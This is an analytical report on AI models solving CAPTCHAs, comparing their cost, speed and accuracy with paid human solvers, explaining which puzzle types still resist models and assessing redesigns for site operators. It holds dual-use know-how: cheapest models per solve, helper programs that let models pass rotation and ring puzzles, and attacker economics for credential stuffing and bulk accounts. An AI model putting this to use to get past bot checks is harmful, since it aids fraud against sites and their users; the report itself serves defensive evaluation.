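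| Solver | Date | Cost per solve | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human services, Motoyama and colleagues | 2009–10 | 0.1 to 2 cents | Median 14 s |
| Human services, Nguyen and colleagues | 2024 | 0.1 to 0.4 cents | |
| Oedipus with Gemini | 2024 | 3.1 cents | Mean 129 s |
| Oedipus with GPT-4 | 2024 | 13.1 cents | Mean 147 s |
| Halligan | 2025 | 2.4 cents | Median 21.8 s |
| GPT-5 on *COGNITION*'s broken types | 2025 | Under 10 cents, without hidden reasoning | Tens of seconds |

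The measured systems' costs do not support the claim. Halligan cost 6 to 24 times as much as human solving services did in 2024. The 10-cent ceiling for GPT-5 is at least 25 times the human services' price and five times the top of Wang and colleagues' own range. GPT-5 may have cost far less than that ceiling on an easy puzzle, but including its hidden reasoning would raise the figure.

A model is cheaper than a service that charges h per accepted answer only if c / p is less than h, so p must exceed c / h. GPT-5 with 3,000 reasoning tokens costs 3.2 cents per call, so it can never be cheaper than a service that charges 0.4 cents, however accurate it is. Qwen3-VL costs 0.031 cents per call, so it is cheaper than even the lowest human price, 0.1 cents, if it solves more than 31% of puzzles. In *COGNITION* it solved more than 80% of Select_Animal puzzles, which would put a solve at about 0.04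 cents, or $0.40 per thousand. If the picture took three times as many tokens as assumed, the cost would still be just under 0.1 cents.

On easy recognition puzzles, a cheap model probably already cost less than paid human solvers in 2025, but the flagship models that scored best overall did not. An operator who tests only the strongest model will overestimate what an attacker has to spend.

The latency claim is better supported. Human services usually answer in 10 to 20 seconds, while GPT-5 takes tens of seconds, which is slower but usable. A United Nations University article describes a tool that sends an image grid to a general vision model and clicks the tiles in 2 to 3 seconds, faster than any human service in these sources.

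Because failed attempts add time, Bursztein and colleagues calculated the expected time per solve by dividing the time per answer by accuracy, just as they divided cost per answer by accuracy to get cost per solve. A human service that takes 14 seconds per answer and gets 88% right needs an expected 16 seconds per solve. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5 took 31.4 seconds per Click_Order puzzle and solved a quarter of them, so its expected time is 126 seconds, longer than the two minutes or so before a reCAPTCHA session expires. The same calculation gives 17 minutes for Oedipus with GPT-4 on the Arkose puzzle.

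GPT-5 passed 28% of Roundtable's trials, against 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely because it reasoned at length and kept selecting and deselecting the same squares until the challenge timed out. Newer models can also be slow. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a test by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences, using a puzzle in which the visitor turns the centre of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven out of ten. A script written for that puzzle took 0.006 seconds and solved all ten.

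### Why models matter where people are cheaper

Human solvers' pay has little room left to fall. Motoyama and colleagues found job advertisements offering $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 and commonly $0.75 in 2010. On one site, the hundred best-paid workers averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 a month later, after a cut in bonuses. At $0.75 per thousand, a worker must solve about 63,000 CAPTCHAs to earn $47, which takes roughly 210 hours at 12 seconds each. Customers still pay about what they paid around 2010.

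Model prices have no comparable floor. Oedipus with GPT-4 cost 13.1 cents per solve in 2024, and a year later Halligan, built on GPT-4o, cost 2.4 cents. The two systems were tested on different puzzles, so the comparison shows only the rough direction of costs. In the 2025 price list that Wang and colleagues used, an output token from Qwen3-VL cost less than a tenth as much as one from GPT-5.

Supply is another difference. When Motoyama and colleagues sent bursts of puzzles to the services, Antigate solved 27 to 41 per second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working. Two others solved about 15 per second, and the remaining two solved eight and four. At busy times of day, answers took about five seconds longer, and DeCaptcher rejected many requests at its base price of $2. Raising the bid to $5 increased its rate from 8 to 18 solves per second.

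Slow answers limit a single session, but an attacker can still match that volume by running many calls at once. Suppose each call takes 20 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time. To reach 41 solves a second, the attacker must start about 68 calls every second, so nearly 1,400 are in progress at once. Providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, so a single account might not allow this. Open models make it easier, because many companies can host the same one. When Qwen3-VL's host stopped offering it during Wang and colleagues' study, they continued with the same model through another company.

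People also need time to learn a new puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues tested this with their own version of Asirra, a CAPTCHA that asks visitors to find the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. Over 12 days, ImageToText's workers solved 39.9% of the puzzles and improved steadily. The next best service solved 20.4%, and most of the others solved less than 7%. DeCaptcher began to support the original Asirra directly 40 days after Microsoft put it on one of its sites, and charged twice its own base price. Halligan, in contrast, solved most of the live puzzles it encountered without any adaptation. Oedipus, given a few example plans, solved a GeeTest puzzle 67.4% of the time, although the puzzle came out in 2023, after Deng and colleagues collected their main dataset.

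Motoyama and colleagues worked out how many CAPTCHAs a specialised program must solve to pay for itself. If the program costs $10,000 to develop, works 30% of the time, and competes with human solvers who charge $0.50 per thousand, it needs 20 million correct answers from more than 65 million attempts. CAPTCHA providers usually changed the puzzle long before that. The owner of one human-solving service told the researchers that automated solving was "a big waste of time". An attacker using an off-the-shelf model has no development cost to recover.

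The price of a solving service also no longer reflects only human work. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial services have begun to combine models with human labour. The service will use whichever is cheaper for a given puzzle, and a customer who buys answers by the thousand may not know whether a person or a model produced them.

Halligan worked on 2Captcha for a month and was fast and accurate enough for the job, but in 2025 such an agent cost far more than paid human solvers. One task record that Teoh and colleagues published lists a rate of 0.001 and a time limit of 120 seconds. If the rate is in dollars, the worker earns a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Halligan cost 2.4 cents per solution, about 24 times that amount, so it would have lost about 2.3 cents on each puzzle it solved.

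Many agents meet CAPTCHAs during ordinary work, such as booking an appointment or filling in a form. The user has no reason to open an account with a solving service, and the model is already running, so a solve only adds some model calls. In Roundtable's trials, the three models worked through 388 puzzle images to pass 36 times, or about eleven images per pass. At one call per image and GPT-5's price without reasoning, a pass would cost about 2.4 cents. Real agents need several calls per image, so the true cost is higher, but it is still small compared with the value of the booking. For a site operator, these visitors are a different problem from an attacker who runs thousands of sessions, because the price will not discourage them.

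### What an account earns

An attacker will pay for a solve as long as getting past the CAPTCHA is worth more than the solve costs. *The Cost of Beating Automated Turing Tests*, an old, undated comparison by the security company Cloudmark, lists the price of CAPTCHA solving, $1.39 per thousand, alongside the prices of accounts sold in bulk. The last two columns show whether an attacker would make money on such an account if the solve were the only expense.

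| Account | Price for one | Halligan at 2.4 cents | Oedipus with GPT-4 at 13.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo or Hotmail | 1 cent | Loss | Loss |
| Twitter | 2 cents | Loss | Loss |
| Verified Gmail, or Facebook | 10 cents | Profit | Loss |
| Facebook with a filled-in profile | 85 cents | Profit | Profit |

Paying human solvers 0.14 cents per CAPTCHA left a profit on every account in the table. Other costs, such as phone numbers for verified accounts, reduce that profit. Cloudmark's prices still explain why the expensive solvers would have mattered little for bulk email accounts.

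Stolen logins are worth more. F5 describes an attacker who tests a million stolen passwords on a site and must solve a CAPTCHA for each. Solving them costs about $1,000. If 1.5% of the passwords work, the attacker gets 15,000 accounts for about 7 cents each. Using Halligan would cost $24,000, or $1.60 per account, which is still affordable if the accounts hold money or stored payment cards.

The unsigned 2026 post has a less generous example, with 100,000 attempts a day, a hit rate of 0.3% and $20 per working account. Revenue is $6,000 a day, or 6 cents per attempt, and the post puts the daily cost of solving at $300. The attack would still be profitable if solving cost $2,400 a day, as it would with Halligan, but not at the $13,100 it would cost with the GPT-4 version of Oedipus. To make the attack unprofitable through the puzzle alone, the operator would have to push the cost of every available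 kind of solver above 6 cents per attempt, because the attacker will use the cheapest. That includes human services, which charge at most 0.7 cents for a picture puzzle, according to the same post.

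## Finding which puzzles still resist, and why

A puzzle can raise an attacker's costs only if models often fail it. In 2025, models often failed six of the 18 puzzle types in *COGNITION*, with average scores of about 20% or less. Whether those types still resist depends on why the models failed, because a newer model or a short program can remove some causes of failure but not others.

### What GPT-5 got wrong

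Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain its answers on the hard puzzle types and compared the explanations with the correct solutions. The clearest pointing error was on Click_Order, where GPT-5 named the icons in the right order (a light bulb, a wheel and a briefcase) but clicked 40 to 300 pixels away from them.

They put a Place_Dot failure in the same category. The dot belonged at position (290, 235), but GPT-5 clicked (565, 895), about 715 pixels away, after describing a sound method for following the car's path. But GPT-5 wrote that the path ended in the "lower central-left area", and it clicked low in the picture. If the coordinates count down from the top edge, as they do on a screen, the path actually ended in the upper part. The click therefore roughly matches the description and both are wrong, so more precise pointing would not have helped.

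The same is true of a Pick_Area puzzle, where GPT-5 picked a region in the top right as the largest, but the correct one was elsewhere. It had estimated size from a general impression of width and shape.

On Dice_Count, GPT-5 answered 92 when the dots added up to 69. Its subtotals for the six panels do add up to 92, so the mistake was in reading the dice. In the four failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the total was too high by 9 to 26. They suspect that GPT-5 counted side faces as top faces, misread digits, or counted some dice twice where panels meet. Any of the three would fit the figures, and the first and last would explain why every total was too high.

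On Patch_Select, GPT-5 confused the solved example with the test picture. It had to find a bridge, an hourglass, a bench and a maple leaf in four different pictures, and each time it described the night-time street festival from the example. The Dice_Count and Place_Dot explanations also come from runs with solved examples. GPT-5 did worse on Place_Dot with the examples than without them, so it may have mixed up pictures there too.

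A written explanation is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, but it helps distinguish a misread picture from a misplaced click. ZDNet Korea's article on the CAPTCHA-X study, *"나는 로봇이 아닙니다" 무너지다…AI가 캡차 83.9%까지 풀어냈다*, reports a similar mixture of failures, including contradictory reasoning, a five-by-five board read as three-by-three, and correct reasoning followed by a click in the wrong place. Written reasoning reduced the average distance between click and target by 14.6%, which would turn a 100-pixel miss into a miss of about 85 pixels.

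### Rings, rotated photographs and insects

Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, tested puzzles that make it easier to separate a model's ability to see the answer from its ability to point to it. They took the puzzles from working darknet sites, which people visit through anonymising software. Many visitors switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking, so the sites use puzzles that work without it. One kind shows coloured rings and asks the visitor to click the ring with a gap, another is the photograph with a rotated centre that Help Net Security described, and the third is a grid of nine squares, some of which contain insects.

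They tried ten puzzles of each kind. They also wrote ordinary image-processing programs for the rings and the rotated photographs, and let the models use the programs' answers.

| Model | Ring with a gap | Rotation: give the angle | Rotation: choose from eight turned pictures | Rotation: given the program's answer | Insect grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
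| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 10% | 10% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 10% | 10% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

On one ring puzzle, Grok correctly identified the only open ring, a cyan one in the lower central area, but could not locate it accurately enough to click it. Its clicks missed by 97 pixels on average, and the test allowed 30. GPT-4o missed by 105 pixels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the program each missed by about 2.

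So only some models have difficulty with pointing. GPT-4o was already old, but Fehrensen and Hubler used it because newer OpenAI models no longer let the user fix the setting that controls randomness. Gemini was accurate but slow, taking 88 seconds per ring puzzle at its default setting, compared with 1.4 seconds for the program.

Grok mostly failed the insect grid because it misnumbered the squares. It located an insect in the middle row on the left but called that square number 5 instead of number 4. It also returned square 10 in a grid of nine. Reasoning raised its score on the insect grid from 10% to 90% but made no difference on the rings.

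The rotation puzzle has eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%, and GPT-4o and Grok did no better than that. They did much better when the researchers turned the picture to all eight positions and asked which one looked right. Recognising a correct alignment is evidently easier for these models than working out the turn that produces it. An attacker's own code can rotate the picture in the same way without the website's cooperation.

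Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to reject correct answers from the rotation program. Fehrensen and Hubler traced this to a flaw in the puzzles, though Help Net Security blames an instinct to overrule the tool. In one puzzle, the best alignment was at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45. The program correctly answered 135, but Gemini rejected this and chose 315. When the researchers supplied the exact angle, Gemini accepted every proposal.

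This explains why Gemini rejected the answer, which was 6 degrees out, but not why it chose a picture that was 174 degrees out, almost upside down. It noticed the small misalignment but still did not find the right rotation.

The models' weakness on the rings and the rotated photographs gives an operator no real protection, because the program could have solved both kinds alone. With the program's help, all the models reached 100% on the rings. Ten successes in ten attempts is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 100%, but even a 69% success rate would be enough to get through.

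### The case for structural limits

Wang and colleagues argue that the resistance of the hard puzzle types is "neither accidental nor an artifact of poor prompting" but comes from structural limits of current models. They say these types all require the solver to give an exact position on a continuous picture, keep track of which object is where, and count or add up things in a cluttered scene. A model may describe a solution that meets all three demands and still fail to produce an acceptable answer.

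Their main evidence is that the same puzzle types stayed hard across models, prompts and retries, and that outside puzzles with the same features were hard too. They conclude that these types are better candidates for long-term deployment than the recognition puzzles.

Some puzzles stay hard across prompts, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the researchers wrote poor prompts. It is weaker evidence about future models, because all seven configurations date from 2025 and models built at the same time may share weaknesses that companies later fix. Wang and colleagues also list "stability across models" as one of the factors that make a puzzle hard, but this describes the scores and cannot explain them.

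They acknowledge that model capabilities may change, and advise operators to monitor solvers and refresh puzzles. The disagreement is about how long the resistance will last. If the limits are structural, models built in a similar way should still fail these puzzle types a year later.

### The six hard types a year later

CaptchaArena, by Zhang and colleagues, provides the best available check because it includes new versions of all six types. The next table compares GPT-5's score in *COGNITION*, with the clearer instructions, to the CaptchaArena scores of three commercial models and of people. Claude Sonnet 4 is about a year older than the other two models.

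| Type | GPT-5 in *COGNITION* | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Dot | 15% | 15.5% | 88.5% | 63.0% | 100% |
| Click Order | 10% | 58.0% | 81.5% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| Rotation Match | 0% | 40.5% | 22.0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Pick Area | 20% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 97.5% |
| Dice Count | 0% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Patch Select | 30% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

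The first column is only roughly comparable with the others, because CaptchaArena uses different pictures and its agents work step by step in a browser, while GPT-5 had to answer in one reply. The tolerances may also differ.

Place Dot is the strongest evidence against a lasting limit. It requires pointing precisely at the end of a path, one of the demands that Wang and colleagues thought would stay hard for models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the two versions, which suggests that the versions are about equally hard, and GPT-5.4 then solved 88.5%. Gemini solved 63.0%, but it submitted an answer on only 67.5% of the puzzles, so about 93% of its submitted answers were right.

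The rise on Click Order is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58% on CaptchaArena's version, while GPT-5, released three months later, scored 10% on *COGNITION*'s. Much of the apparent progress must therefore come from the different pictures or from letting the model click one icon at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved 55% of Click Order puzzles in the CAPTCHA-X study, so the puzzle type was probably never as hard as its *COGNITION* score made it look.

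The browser version of Rotation Match also makes the task easier. Each press of an arrow turns the object by 45 degrees and shows the result, so the agent can compare pictures instead of naming an angle in advance. Almost the same change helped the models in the Bern study.

On Pick Area, the three commercial models do no better than random clicking. The largest region covers 38.8% of the picture on average, so a random click succeeds 38.8% of the time, and the models scored 36.0% to 37.5%. They show no sign of being able to find the largest region, but the puzzle is still weak, because a site that allowed three attempts would admit a solver that clicked at random 77% of the time.

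Scores stayed low for every commercial model only on Dice Count and Patch Select. With 200 puzzles of each type, the 95% intervals for the best scores run from about 17% to 29% for Dice Count and 8% to 18% for Patch Select. GPT-5's 30% on Patch Select came from only ten puzzles, so the lower 2026 scores don't show that models got worse.

A puzzle's name is not a reliable guide to its difficulty. HLL, by Song, Su and colleagues, includes a family in which the agent clicks icons in sequence, much like CaptchaArena's Click Order. GPT-5.4 solved 25.25% of the puzzles in the HLL family and 81.5% of those in Click Order. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in HLL, solved 55.5% of the HLL family, its lowest score on any of the benchmark's ten families. On each of the other nine, at least one agent scored 88% or more.

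### The types that were already weak

CaptchaArena's other 14 types include 12 that *COGNITION* classed as broken or borderline, and two that it left out, Hold Button and Slide Puzzle.

| Type | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Select Animal | 100% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Dart Count | 94.5% | 43.5% | 82.5% | 98.0% |
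| Image Matching | 93.5% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Bingo | 48.0% | 20.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Geometry Click | 89.5% | 92.0% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Connect Icon | 60.5% | 45.0% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Coordinates | 87.5% | 28.5% | 77.5% | 98.5% |
| Misleading Click | 83.0% | 23.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Path Finder | 49.5% | 54.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Unusual Detection | 13.5% | 16.5% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Object Match | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71.0% | 95.5% |
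| Image Recognition | 39.5% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Slide Puzzle | 16.5% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 99.5% |

Slide Puzzle was the only type on which none of the three models reached 64%. A low score from one model is weak evidence that a puzzle keeps bots out. GPT-5.4 solved only 23% of Misleading Click, where the visitor can click anywhere except on a cartoon character, but the small open model Qwen3.5-9B solved 93.5%. Sliders are also easier for bots than the last row suggests, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98.25% of the ones in HLL.

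*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reports an earlier retest of the older puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved 100% of Select Animal, and models solved 80% to 90% of Bingo. These results show only that weak puzzle types became weaker. They do not test the claim about structural limits, because *COGNITION* had already put both types in its broken tier and GPT-5 had already solved more than 95% of Select Animal.

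GPT-5.4 solved 20% of the Bingo puzzles in CaptchaArena, far below what the retest reports for earlier models. One possible reason is that the retest gave its agents more information. In its main browser tests, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* gave agents a list of page elements and some data about the puzzle with each screenshot, while CaptchaArena's agents had only the screenshot. If the retest also provided this extra information, some agents may have read part of the board from the page.

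*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* attributes these results to the older puzzles breaking into short steps that an agent can check one at a time. On Bingo, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 took a screenshot, wrote the board out as rows, looked for a swap that completed a line, clicked two cells and submitted. A three-by-three board has only 36 possible swaps, so finding the right one is easy once the agent has read the icons correctly.

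Breaking a puzzle into steps does not help a model that misreads the image, such as the dice in Dice Count. That puzzle also breaks into steps, and its arithmetic is trivial, but the best score on it in CaptchaArena was 22.5%.

### Models released since summer 2026

The evidence on newer models is mixed and consists of single cases and partial results. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), a Chinese-language article from September, reports that GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Its levels include finding a hidden character on a wall of graffiti, drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. Finishing the game shows that GPT-6 can solve a wide range of visual and interactive puzzles, but not how often it would pass each one on the first attempt.

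The same month, a report by Anthropic included a transcript of one of its strongest Claude models failing a simple test, which was to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly, doubted its own conclusions and took so long that the challenge expired. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of this incident, and *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) covers the same report. GPT-5 failed similarly in Roundtable's trials, where long reasoning also exceeded the time limit. A model that deliberated less might have passed, or might have picked the wrong shape.

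*DarKnight* (October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of the CAPTCHAs from darknet sites, most of which are distorted text. In HLL, four agents built on earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, read 100% of the distorted text. The two results are compatible because the darknet versions hide the characters behind heavier visual interference. Models can still often fail on some versions of a puzzle type they solved long ago.

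None of these reports gives model scores by puzzle type alongside human scores for the same puzzles. Models may therefore have started solving Dice Count and Patch Select since CaptchaArena's tests without anyone publishing the result.

### What the surviving types share

Dice Count and Patch Select both require many small visual judgements, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Dice Count shows up to six pictures of several dice each, and Patch Select has 16 or 25 squares to judge. The page gives no sign along the way that a die or a square has been misjudged.

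Requiring every square to be right magnifies differences between people and models. Suppose an object's edge crosses six squares that are hard to judge, and the rest are easy. A person who judges each hard square correctly 95% of the time gets the whole grid right 74% of the time (0.95⁶), compared with 12% for a model that is right 70% of the time on each (0.7⁶). The six squares and the two rates are invented, but the results are close to the scores in CaptchaArena.

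The protection is also fragile. By the same calculation, if the site accepts one wrong square, the person's success rate rises to 97% and the model's to 42%. reCAPTCHA appears to accept some mistakes, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb's AI assistant got about half of reCAPTCHA's single-photograph grids exactly right, several times the best score on Patch Select. Other CAPTCHAs with this layout may therefore be less resistant than CaptchaArena's version.

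Training has not yet overcome Patch Select or Dice Count either. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,000 of their puzzles, then let it practise in the browser, with the page's checker supplying the reward. Its score rose from 0% to 94.5% on Rotation Match, and from 0% to 85.7% on Unusual Detection, slightly above the human score. It reached only 10.4% on Patch Select and 7.3% on Dice Count. Allowing five attempts per puzzle raised those scores to 31.0% and 22.5%.

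That is some evidence of a deeper difficulty, but the training did not change the part of the model that processes images, which most needed to improve if the difficulty lies in reading the picture. The trained model also solved only 20.1% of Place Dot, which GPT-5.4 handled well without such training, so a failure after training does not prove that a puzzle type is hard for models in general.

### Whether people find them hard too

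The two types that resist models best are also among the hardest for people. People scored below 90% on only four of CaptchaArena's types: Image Recognition, Patch Select, Dice Count and Unusual Detection. Dice Count was also the slowest type, with a median of 30.8 seconds compared with an average of 8.5 seconds across all types.

The next table covers the four types on which the best commercial model scored 40% or less. The three-attempt column uses the retry formula, which assumes independent attempts.

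| Type | Best commercial model, one attempt | Same model, three attempts | People, one attempt | Median time for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Select | 12.5% | 33% | 73.5% | 5.3 s |
| Dice Count | 22.5% | 53% | 83.0% | 30.8 s |
| Pick Area | 37.5% | 76% | 97.5% | 2.4 s |
| Slide Puzzle | 40.0% | 78% | 99.5% | 9.2 s |

The gap between people and the best model is about 60 points in every row. Pick Area and Slide Puzzle are easy for people, but the model gets past them about three times out of four when it has three attempts. Patch Select keeps the model out most of the time, but it also rejects more than a quarter of people's first answers.

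A low human score can also mean the answer key is doubtful. People solved only 65.5% of Image Recognition puzzles, which ask for every photograph in a grid that shows, for example, a crosswalk. Zhang and colleagues think some photographs are ambiguous. GPT-5.4 scored 64.0% on the same puzzles, so neither people nor models have an advantage. Ambiguity probably also explains some of the rejected answers on Patch Select, because the researchers labelled those grids by hand and had to settle disagreements about which squares counted.

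Other human scores are lower still. 爱范儿 cites a 2023 study in which people solved 50% to 85% of CAPTCHAs, compared with 85% to 100% for published attacks on the same types.

CaptchaArena's human scores come from two people who each solved 2,000 puzzles over ten days, so they must have been well practiced by the end. They also worked without the distractions or small screens that many visitors have. Visitors who meet Dice Count once while signing up for an account may well do worse than 83%.

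## Redesigning a puzzle and testing the new version

Dice Count and Patch Select keep most models out, but they also reject too many people for most operators to use with customers. Operators can instead harden a puzzle, which means changing it so that models fail more often while people still pass. In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues hardened one of the weakest puzzle types.

### From "select the animal" to "click the eyes"

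In the original puzzle, Select_Animal, the visitor sees a small grid and picks every cell containing a named animal, such as a fox. Most of the models solved more than 90% of these puzzles. Wang and colleagues blame the format, because picking a cell requires only a rough idea of what is in it. They advise operators to replace choices between cells with clicks on exact positions, add a little counting, and combine several such tasks in one puzzle. Operators should then check that people can still solve it, and vary its look and wording from time to time.

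In the new version, the visitor must click every visible eye of the animal, with a tolerance of 15 pixels. Some animals face the camera and others stand in profile, so the right answer may be one or two clicks.

| Model | Original puzzle | Eyes version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Over 95% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Over 95% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Over 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 90% | 0% |
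| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Over 80% | 20.0% |

The models made two kinds of mistakes. Sometimes they clicked where a second eye would be on an animal shown in profile, so the click landed on its cheek. At other times they clicked the face but missed the eye by more than the tolerance.

The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the new scores are imprecise. Wang and colleagues do not say how many new puzzles they used. The original type had 30, and the new scores of 23.3% and 20.0% match 7 and 6 solves out of 30. If the new set also had 30, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 23.3% with a true rate between 10% and 42%. By the retry formula, Claude's 23.3% means it would get through within three attempts 55% of the time.

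Wang and colleagues' results do not support their expectation that such redesigns will drive attackers from cheap general models to costly specialised solvers. Qwen3-VL, by far the cheapest of the six models, scored lowest on the original puzzle but was one of the two that still solved the new one. At the 0.03 cents per call worked out earlier, a Qwen3-VL solve costs about 0.15 cents, up from about 0.04 cents on the original puzzle. Human solving services charge 0.1 to 0.4 cents. An operator who had tested only GPT and Gemini models would have concluded that models could not solve the new puzzle.

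The redesign also changed two things at once, so the scores do not show whether the precise clicking or the counting stopped the models. If it was the clicking, newer models can probably already get past it. Place Dot in CaptchaArena has a tighter tolerance of 12.5 pixels, and GPT-5.4, released seven months after GPT-5, solved 88.5% of those puzzles. If it clicked each eye as reliably and counted the eyes correctly, it would pass 88.5% of the animals in profile and 78% of those facing the camera.

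Wang and colleagues write that the change "does not impose a proportional burden on human users" because people find eyes without effort. They ran no trials with people, so they have no evidence for this, although in their ethics statement they advise operators to measure human completion times and failure rates before rollout.

Some indirect evidence is in their favour, since the two people who tested CaptchaArena solved all 200 Place Dot puzzles. But those testers worked on a large fixed screen. On a phone that shows the picture at half size, a visitor would have to tap inside a circle 15 pixels across. An eye can also be closed or half hidden by fur, which makes the right answer less clear than it is for a dot on a map.

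### Twenty-seven puzzles built against agents

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues invented 27 new puzzle types instead of repairing old ones. They designed them around things that people do easily and computer-use agents do badly. Agents often misread depth, shadows and reflections. They also have trouble combining what they see over several moments, counting exactly, remembering an intermediate result, and turning a correct decision into the right mouse movement.

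In Box Folding, the visitor picks the cube that a flat pattern would fold into. In Red Dot, the visitor clicks dots as they appear, within a time limit. Several other types hide a shape in moving visual noise. A person sees the shape at once because it moves differently from its background, but a single frame shows only noise. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes another CAPTCHA that works this way. Scripts generate the puzzles for 25 of the 27 types, along with their answers, so nobody has to label them and new ones can be made indefinitely.

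Liu and colleagues screened the puzzle types with Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the six models in the final test, so their selection favours low scores. The screening cannot explain all of the result, because it kept any type that Gemini solved less than 30% of the time, and the six models averaged between 0.9% and 5.9%. But the results are weak evidence of how a new puzzle idea would do without screening.

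The human participants, who had a background in computer science and no time limit, scored 98.8%, failing three of 268 puzzles. They took 31 seconds on average, but more than a minute on four of the puzzle types. The slowest type, 3D Viewpoint, took 121 seconds, about as long as a whole reCAPTCHA session.

Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, who solved 85.2% of 216 puzzles. They failed about one puzzle in seven, compared with about one in 90 for the first group. The oldest participant, aged between 80 and 90, solved 18 of 27. Eight people are a small sample, but their score is a better guide for a public website than the first group's. They still scored 79 percentage points higher than the best agent.

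Loading time adds to the burden. Ten of the types use animations, and the average download for one puzzle ranges from 0.47 to 9.23 MiB. At 10 megabits per second, the largest would take nearly eight seconds to download before the visitor could begin.

### How firm the low scores are

More reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's solve rate only a little, from 0.6% at the lowest setting to 3.2% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's results varied somewhat with the agent framework. On a subset of 135 puzzles, it solved none with one framework, two with Browser Use and six with Anthropic's own Claude Cowork. These counts are too small to rank the frameworks, and in the main test it had solved four of the same 135 with Browser Use.

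In another test, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each puzzle type, written by Gemini 3 Pro after it read the puzzles' code. The average score rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, which they count as evidence of robustness. But the score on Red Dot rose from 15% to 100%, and that 85-point rise, averaged over 27 types, accounts for 3.1 of the 3.2 points gained. A site that served Red Dot, or that served all 27 types and let visitors skip puzzles, would have no protection against a model given that hint.

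The zero scores on the motion puzzles need the same caution as those of agents that could not hold down a button. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 50 animated puzzles it tried. At each step, the agent received a still screenshot, in which a shape that appears only in motion is nearly invisible. Liu and colleagues did not test a solver that could compare successive frames, so the scores apply only to current screenshot-based agents.

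### What one solve costs

Liu and colleagues call attacks on their puzzles "financially ruinous" and cite GPT-5.2's $3,122 bill. They ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on only a 135-puzzle subset of the 519-puzzle test set, because the two models were expensive and sometimes took up to an hour over a single step. GPT-5.2's scores on the separate puzzle types add up to eight solves, which is 5.9% of 135, so each solve cost about $390. Applying the 5.9% rate to all 519 puzzles would wrongly give about 31 solves at $102 each.

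The same count for the other models gives the following costs.

| Model | Puzzles tried | Solved | Total bill | Cost per attempt | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122.30 | $23.13 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224.00 | $1.66 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50.10 | $0.10 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28.30 | $0.05 | $5.66 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | $26.60 | $0.05 | $4.43 |
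| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.01 | $0.46 |

The most expensive model cost about 840 times as much per solve as the cheapest, Gemini 3 Flash, which an attacker would use. The figure of 46 cents per solve for Gemini 3 Flash may be too low. The model used an average of 18,500 reasoning tokens, apparently per puzzle, or 9.6 million for 519 puzzles. At the $2.50 per million output tokens that Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Flash, those tokens alone would have cost $24, or $1.71 per solve.

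Either figure is more than a hundred times what human CAPTCHA-solving services charge. The puzzles raise the human price much less. A worker who needs 31 seconds instead of about 12 would have to earn two and a half times as much per answer to make the same hourly wage, but the price would still be around a cent or less. An attacker who finds the models too expensive would go back to hiring people. Red Dot also costs less to attack than the averages suggest, because an attacker using a model that solves every Red Dot puzzle pays for only one attempt per solve, somewhere between 1 and 5 cents.

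### Illusions and spatial puzzles

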